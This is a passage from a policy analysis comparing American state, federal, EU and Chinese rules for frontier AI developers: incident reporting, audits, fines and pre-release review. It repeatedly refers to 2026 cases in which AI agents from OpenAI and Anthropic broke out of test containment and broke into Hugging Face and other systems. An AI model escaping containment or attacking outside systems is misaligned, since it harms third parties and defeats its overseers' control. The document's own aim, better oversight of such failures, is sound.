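| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

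Developers in the basic tier must publish a short report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. All four texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the 2026 break-ins would probably have fallen outside their laws too. The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury from two of the definition's four clauses, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. The 72 hours for reporting would begin when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, which gives a badly organised company less room to claim it hadn't discovered the incident yet.

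### What each state added

California's main addition was reporting on internal deployment. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. Officials can therefore learn about unreleased models. But the summaries contain the developer's own conclusions, and a developer can choose a different schedule just by notifying the office. New York and Illinois copied the requirement, but there the state must agree to any change of schedule.

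New York added a register and an office to run it, known as DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. The requirement is much weaker than licensing because the law doesn't let the office reject a developer for being unsafe. Unlike California's office, DIGIT has an income, because registered developers share its costs, and it can write rules that require further reports.

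Illinois added a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including its own safety framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the executives responsible for safety have enough authority. The company then publishes a redacted report on its website.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, while New York dropped it after fierce opposition. The Illinois version forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The engrossed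 text also gives state officials access only to a redacted report, so they may not see the parts they most need to check.

Two California bills deal with those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. SB 813, in its original form, had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. Enrolment would make a bad auditor easier to trace. The legal defence is riskier because it would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Neither bill stops developers from choosing their own auditor or certifier, and SB 53 doesn't require them to have one.

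### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each very large developer would have to hire one to examine it continuously. The IVO would need access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover internal deployment as well as released models.

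At least every six months, the IVO would send the same report to the government and the company, listing weaknesses and recommending corrections. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to state whether those plans were good enough, and the company would have to pass that opinion on to the government. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

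An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued.

The bill fines a very large developer for refusing to hire an IVO, blocking its access or misleading the government, but short of such an emergency, it has no fine for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. Regulations could require corrections in some circumstances. Without such regulations, a company could receive a damning opinion, publish a summary and continue as before.

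The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until about the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first capable IVO got its licence three months later, today's very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire one. Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the IVO model and takes no money from AI companies, welcomed the bill but wants to keep refining it.

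### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations illustrate the effect of these tiers.

The incumbent earns $60 billion a year and has spent $40 billion on AI over three years. The start-up has 150 employees and earns $5 million a year. It has spent $3 billion of its investors' money over three years, including $1.2 billion last year. The foreign developer earns $200 million a year, has spent $800 million over three years, and publishes its model's weights. It has no office in the United States.

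| Duty | Incumbent | Start-up | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report with each new model | Yes | Yes | On paper |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | On paper |
| Safety framework and internal deployment summaries | Yes | No | No |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | Yes | No | No |
| Fines under SB 53 and RAISE | Yes | No | No |
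| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Very large | Basic | Basic |
| Licensed IVO | Yes | No | No |
| Fines under the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to collect |

The start-up has the least experience of handling dangerous models and far lighter duties than the incumbent. California and New York require it to report critical safety incidents, but their laws allow fines only against large developers. It doesn't have to register anywhere, so officials may not know it exists until it releases a model or reports an incident. If it used its model only internally, they could remain unaware of it for years.

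The FRONTIER Act at least allows fines against every frontier developer. But it classifies a company as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. The start-up has spent three times the required amount but fails the revenue test, while the foreign developer passes the revenue test but fails the spending test. Changing the "and" between the two tests to "or" would put both companies in the large tier, where they would need a framework and an annual audit.

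Other tests would have covered the start-up, including the $1 billion spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. New York originally based its definition of a large developer on computing, but the 2026 amendment based it on revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The start-up would probably have qualified as large under the original definition.

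If the start-up began selling its model and earned $10 million a month, it would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue test within about four months, because the bill checks each month how much a company has earned over the past 36 months. At that rate it would never count as large under the state laws, since $120 million a year is far below their $500 million threshold. A company that did pass $500 million would count as large only from the following calendar year, and a fast-growing company can change a great deal during such a delay, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

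Suppose the two careless developers in the earlier example of ten had little revenue. Illinois's audits would then reach only the eight careful ones, and even halving the risk from those eight would do little to reduce the total.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. RAISE applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so the law may cover a foreign developer's model as soon as somebody runs a copy there. But New York has little power to make the developer write a report. An American company that downloads and alters the model probably isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because that term covers someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on training. A dangerous model could therefore be in wide use in California with nobody in the country required to report on it.

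An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would go a little further, because it would also cover altered versions of the model and bind anyone who knew about the order and was working with the developer to distribute the model. An American hosting company might therefore have to stop offering the weights. The order could do nothing about copies people had already downloaded.

If the foreign developer reached the same capability with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the four laws would apply to it. The Under Secretary couldn't fix this by regulation, because the bill allows the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to go up but not down. That is an odd choice when training methods are getting more efficient. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and can recommend changes in either direction, but they take effect only if the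 legislature adopts them.

### The case for sparing small companies

Supporters of these tiers mainly worry about the cost of compliance. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $3 million a year. An incumbent with $60 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.005% of it, while a start-up with $5 million would pay 60%. The start-up might hire two fewer researchers or decide not to train a frontier model, and customers would have fewer products to choose from. If only the largest companies could afford to comply, the rules would also protect them from competitors.

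Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues on this basis that the bill should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Another argument is that a company with almost no revenue usually has few customers, so fewer people can misuse its model. Regulators also have limited staff and may reasonably start with the products that most people use.

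These are good reasons to exempt a small company with a weak model. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", though it conceded that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future. But the invented start-up is at the frontier. Its revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford, because investors are paying its bills. It spends $1.2 billion a year, and $3 million is only 0.25% of that.

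The argument about customers works fairly well for misuse of a model that people reach through the company's own website. It doesn't work for open weights, model theft, or an agent that escapes during a test, all of which can cause problems before the company has any revenue.

Cheaper duties for small frontier developers could address much of the concern about cost. The regulator could give these developers a standard framework to adapt, pay for their first audit from larger companies' fees, and require continuous assessments only of the largest companies. Registration costs very little, so it should apply to every developer above 10^26 operations.

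### Fines and the saving from breaking the rules

The fines in the state laws are tiny for the incumbent, which earns $1 million about every nine minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour.

A fine deters a company that weighs costs and benefits only if the expected penalty is greater than what the company saves by breaking the rule. If p is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, F is the fine and S is the saving, the condition is:

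p × F > S

Suppose the incumbent could save $20 million by skipping the monitoring its framework promises for agent tests, and skips it for 100 days. The table is based on the assumption that a court treats this as a single violation and imposes the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.002% | Even certain punishment isn't enough |
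| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.005% | Even certain punishment isn't enough |
| FRONTIER Act | $100 million | 0.17% | More than 20% |

The daily fine in the federal bill makes a large difference. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $1 billion over the same 100 days, and anyone who deliberately violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. But even $100 million could be too little to deter the company if cutting corners let it release a model a month early. If 5% of the incumbent's monthly revenue of $5 billion depended on that model, the extra month would be worth $250 million.

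These calculations probably understate the pressure on a large company. An attorney general might count each missing report or false statement as a separate violation. A public lawsuit could also drive away customers and lead to claims from people the company had harmed. Many managers also obey the law without calculating the fine. A careless start-up might not respond to any of this, because it pays no fine under SB 53 or RAISE and may not know that it is breaking a promise.

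Effective deterrence requires both a high enough chance of detection and a large enough fine. In California and New York, nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows its framework, so detection depends heavily on whistleblowers, journalists and accidents. SB 53 does protect safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. An honest yearly audit would make detection much more likely, but in Illinois the fine would still be too small to outweigh a $20 million saving. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four measures that combines audits with substantial fines.

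Fines based on a percentage of revenue would solve the problem for the incumbent but not for the start-up. One percent of $60 billion is $600 million, but one percent of $5 million is only $50,000. A better rule would cap fines at a percentage of revenue or of AI spending, whichever is higher. One percent of the start-up's yearly spending is $12 million, which would be a substantial penalty.

### Compliance without adequacy

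The most important criticism of the state laws is that they require a developer to follow its own safety framework but don't require the framework to be adequate. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, protects its weights and manages internal deployment. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the developer must do when a model crosses one. Cohere's framework scored 8% in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, and a framework that weak could be lawful if it described an approach to each of the ten topics.

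The laws may discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one large developer promises in its framework that outside testers will finish testing a new model before employees can use it, but gives staff access a week early. Another promises only to "consider" outside testing and does none. The first has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second has complied. A lawyer for either company would recommend vaguer language in next year's framework.

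Illinois's auditors check whether a developer does what it says, so one that faithfully follows a poor framework could still get a clean report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from transparency to independent verification, which is true of compliance but not of the framework's quality.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, argues that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 makes companies disclose their practices, which should produce the evidence for better rules later. The authors know the law well, but some of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including Anthropic and the California agency that receives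 incident reports.

Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues did, and makes it embarrassing to have the worst one. SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal obligations. xAI broke only a promise when it released Grok 4 without the usual report on its evaluations. A large developer that did so today would violate the law, which requires a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

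These are persuasive reasons to begin with disclosure, but less so for careless developers, which have already shown that they can live with bad publicity. The evidence will also be poor if the reporting rules don't cover the most informative events. Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In their report, published in November 2026 as state agencies were preparing their own recommendations on incident reporting, they say that California needs stronger evaluation and must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

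Some minimum requirements wouldn't have to wait for better science. The law could already demand the basic containment checks that developers missed in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks and having IVOs judge whether the largest developers' practices were adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead leave that judgement to the government.

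The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion, and the model fails. No existing method can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the result would depend largely on the IVO's assumptions. The test also lets a very useful model impose a greater danger on people who may get few of its benefits, whereas a nuclear regulator doesn't accept a higher chance of core damage because a plant sells more electricity.

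IVOs would have some reason to be strict, since the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But the developer would choose its own IVO, and the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity might help to attract insurers and large testing firms to a new market. It also removes most of the threat of lawsuits, which could otherwise keep IVOs strict if the Under Secretary were too busy or too friendly with the industry to revoke licences.

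### Should Congress override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the Act targets. A state could argue, however, that a duty already in force isn't "new".

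States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set conditions for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

The case for a single federal law is that developers sell the same model in every state. A company shouldn't have to send three versions of an incident report to three offices during an emergency, and dozens more states could pass their own laws. A national regulator could also hire a few good experts instead of competing with fifty states for them.

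The current burden is smaller than this suggests, because the three laws use nearly the same definitions and each lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The differences have also been useful. Illinois passed the audit requirement about nine months after California decided against one, and other governments will be able to see how it works. CSIS similarly describes the states as test beds whose experience should shape a federal law.

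The Trump administration has pushed for federal control of AI regulation. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and included plans to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

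The July text is stricter than any of the three state laws on incidents, audits and fines, so it doesn't match opponents' fear of losing state protections in exchange for weak federal ones. But Congress could weaken those duties as it reworks the text and keep the ban on state laws. A later administration could also leave the Under Secretary's office understaffed, and states would then be unable to fill the gap.

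The bill sets no delay for overriding state law, so it would presumably do so as soon as the president signed it. But the federal incident reporting system could take another 180 days, and the duty to publish a framework would start a year after the signing. For several months, a large developer in California could therefore have fewer enforceable duties than it has now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one took effect.

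## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The hypothetical start-up and foreign developer mostly escape the American laws, but both would have heavy duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has no revenue test. It classifies models by their capabilities and training computation, and its threshold for the stricter duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one.

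The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How the Act sorts models

| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
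| General-purpose | As a rough guide, above 10^23 operations and able to produce text, speech, images or video | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| General-purpose under a free and open licence | The same, if the model carries no systemic risk | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
| Systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | All the general duties, plus testing, reducing severe risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attack |

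"Systemic risk" roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's examples include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The Act settles one of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Its preamble says that the total includes computation spent on generating training data and on fine-tuning, as well as on the main training run.

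Passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest by arguing that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, for example because its capabilities are far behind the leaders'. The Commission can accept or reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the model's size, training data and number of users. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can prompt this with a formal alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Six months after designation, a developer can ask for its model to be removed from the category if it has new reasons.

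The Commission can change the threshold as training methods improve, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise its thresholds. The EU's lower threshold also covers the foreign developer's model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is exempt from all the American laws.

### A start-up's path through the rules

If the start-up plans to train a model with 10^26 operations and sell it in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the start-up would normally have to give notice before training ends.

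The Act describes the next duties in general terms. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. If the start-up signs the chapter, it must finish a safety framework within four weeks of its notification and send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

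The start-up must then assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it decides in advance how much is acceptable, and it may not release the model if testing shows more. Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too. The start-up can go without them if it searches properly and finds nobody suitable, or can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

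The chapter also covers security. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions measures against unauthorised network access and insiders, and protection for the parameters of unreleased models. Before putting the model on the market, the start-up sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards, but it doesn't need approval and can release the model the same day. It normally has to update the report on its most capable model at least every six months.

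If the AI Office doubts the report, it can ask for more information and then examine the model itself. Unlike SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework, however weak, the Act requires a developer to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission can therefore find a framework inadequate even if the developer follows it perfectly. However, the start-up sets its own limits on acceptable risk, and the Commission would have to show that those limits were unreasonable.

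The chapter allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, and its preamble suggests excusing them from some of the reporting. The AI Office can also help them find outside testers. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either annual sales of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million. The start-up has 150 employees and $5 million in revenue, so it would qualify unless a larger company controlled it, even though it spends more than a billion dollars a year. It would still have to do the risk assessment, and the AI Office should be slow to excuse a company that spends so much from reporting.

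### Incident deadlines

A signatory must report a serious incident if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model directly or indirectly caused the incident. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
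| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. They must keep the reports for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The second row would probably have covered the break-ins of 2026, because it requires neither an injury nor a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so its report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by 24 July and would have had until 29 July to report them, the day before it told the public.

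As in California, though, the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but said the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press.

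The law firm Latham & Watkins criticised the Code in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* for not making clear what counts as a serious incident. A developer can dispute whether a breach was "serious", though it has less room to do so than under California's definition.

The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. The AI Act has no equivalent to the FAA's leniency for companies that disclose their own violations. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published the most about their break-ins, are the two companies the Commission is now preparing to investigate.

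### Who signed the Code

About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code by August 2025, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the Code. No Chinese developer had signed. The table compares the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026.

| Company | Signed by August 2025 | Safety grade (out of 4.3) |
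|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | whole Code | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | whole Code | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | whole Code (as Google) | 2.01 |
| Meta | nothing | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | nothing | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | nothing | 0.87 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | nothing | 0.47 |
| Mistral | whole Code | 0.33 |

The four full signatories have an average grade of 1.82 and the four companies that signed nothing average 0.89, so on the whole the Code attracted the companies that needed it less. But two of the three companies with the lowest grades, xAI and Mistral, did accept the safety chapter. Grades based on public documents can also miss safety frameworks that companies haven't published. Mistral had published none when the institute graded it, but the Code mainly requires signatories to give their framework to the AI Office. They need to publish only a summary, and only where it would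 help to reduce the risks.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to show some other way of meeting them. The Commission has warned that developers that don't sign may get more requests for information. A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission can take the Code's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

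This gives a large American company a fairly good reason to sign. A careless company may prefer the vaguer duties in the Act. If a signatory misses the five-day deadline, the AI Office can easily show that its report was late. The Act only requires reports "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed could argue for weeks that it wasn't late. The AI Office will probably have to spend the most effort on the companies that have given it the least information.

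### Industry's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. He has a point about outside testing, because the Act's articles require only evaluation and adversarial testing, and its preamble says the testing may be internal or external. A company that did all its own testing would therefore break the Code but might not break the law. Virkkunen, however, told ECO that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts.

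The Commission usually answers that nobody has to sign the Code, but this is less reassuring if officials treat it as their standard for everyone. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be following all three of its chapters in another way.

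xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter and to what it saw as damage to innovation. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. It later agreed to postpone those for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027.

According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said competition had become so fierce that companies might release products without enough testing, which she sees as a reason for rules. She also predicted that countries now avoiding regulation would soon change their minds. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so any large fine under the Act could turn into a trade dispute.

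### Foreign developers, open weights and modified models

The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. Chinese companies were among those that received the office's first questions.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the exemptions for open models don't apply to models that carry systemic risk. DeepSeek therefore has the same duties as OpenAI if it offers a model in Europe that was trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if it publishes the weights.

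Enforcing those duties is harder. Like the American authorities, the Commission couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded, and a company with no sales or property in Europe might ignore a fine. A developer can also exclude the EU from its licence. According to the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway becomes responsible for the model. This rule is sensible, but a small software company can't examine how a Chinese laboratory trained its model.

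Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost many millions of dollars. Removing a model's safeguards can take less than a thousandth of that computation, so a company that did this and published the result would have no duties as the model's provider.

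The rule protects thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the change makes it. The main protection against harmful changes that take little computation is the original developer's risk assessment, which should consider what people could do with the weights. A separate rule for anyone who publishes a version with the safeguards removed would cover more of these changes.

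### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents and information, examine a model, and require a developer to fix problems. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers it runs on. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and more. It can also make a developer switch off the logs that would record what the examiners did, so the developer can't easily find out which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model to pass them.

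The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. When choosing them, it considers whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the Commission's choice but can't pick somebody else. This avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. Under the Code of Practice, however, each developer still chooses its own outside testers.

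If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based only on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. In an ordinary case, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented incumbent, whose turnover is $60 billion a year, that is $1.8 billion. If it could save $20 million by not monitoring its agents, a 1.1% chance of the maximum fine would deter it, compared with more than 20% under the FRONTIER Act. If it could gain $250 million by releasing a model a month early, a chance of about 14% would deter it.

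The rule is effective against the start-up because the cap on fines has a €15 million minimum. Three percent of the start-up's revenue is only $150,000, but €15 million is about three times its revenue and somewhat over 1% of its yearly spending. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to fix problems to be more common than large fines in the first year, and he thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more.

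The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a problem without going through their managers.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summaries. Virkkunen said about ten companies received the first set and twenty the second, while Mondaq reports more than thirty for the second set alone.

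The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission also sent companies guidance on how outside testing should work. This was a useful way to start with developers of uneven competence, because weak ones would learn what the regulator expected before they faced a penalty.

On 6 November, 118 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, which the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes. The two companies had to list every case in which a model had broken containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. These are good questions, and they cover near misses that no incident rule would have caught. But other developers had incidents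 too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Asking all ten leading companies would have taken little more effort and might have uncovered break-ins at companies that had never looked for them.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. So after four months, the AI Office had publicly used only its mildest power and had not fined anyone.

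### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Any case over the break-ins will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers agents that escape during a test. He said the law's drafters never foresaw such escapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

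An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office won't police the testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a government would want the power to step in after an escape, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power.

The Commission has better arguments in the text. The duty to reduce systemic risk expressly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although legislators probably had planned trials in mind. Nor would the exemption help a developer whose agent ran on a model that Europeans could already buy. However, the break-ins happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines, and the companies could argue that it can't punish them for earlier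 conduct.

If the companies win, the AI Office will have little authority over a developer's most dangerous tests until the model is on sale. The EU could fix this by amending the exemption to exclude tests of agents that can attack other people's computers. The start-up could also use a powerful model internally for years, and the Act might not apply if it never offered the model or a service based on it in Europe. California at least requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use.

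### Ten leading developers and too few examiners

The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on policy, research funding or other parts of the Act. If 30 staff examined the ten companies in the first set of requests, each company would get three people. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, plus visiting teams, though a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's models.

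The Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel has already contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. But most of its members have academic jobs, so they can't replace full-time examiners. The panel also can't ask a developer for information unless at least a third of its members agree.

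The AI Office also needs somewhere to run its tests. In September the Commission was still building secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, the Office will find it hard to use its power to demand a model's weights, because examiners would have to work on the developer's computers or find another place secure enough to protect the weights from theft.

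With so few people, the AI Office should probably examine only one or two models fully before the end of 2027, including one from a developer that hasn't signed the Code. If it examines only OpenAI and Anthropic, it will learn more about the two companies that already publish the most, and Meta and DeepSeek will have little reason to expect an examination.

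## Permission before release: China's filing system and the US government's reviews

In the European Union, a developer can release a model on the same day it sends the AI Office its report. In China, a company needs the government's agreement before it offers a chatbot to the public. No US law requires this, but since June 2026 the US government has reviewed some models before release and has delayed models from two developers.

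### How filing works in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot. The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the rest of the Chinese internet. Officials call the process filing rather than licensing, but a company can't legally launch a covered service without it.

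The company first tests its own model. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the national office, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services that pass. An app that uses someone else's filed model needs only a lighter registration with the provincial office.

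By the end of 2024, the national office had filed 302 services and the provincial offices had registered 105 apps. By November 2025, those totals had risen to just over 600 services and about 300 apps. The regulator doesn't publish the number of rejections, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test is to pass.

The test itself comes from a technical standard of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight of them concern "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover unfair business practices, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The company writes banks of questions and must reach these pass rates:

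| Type of question | Smallest allowed bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
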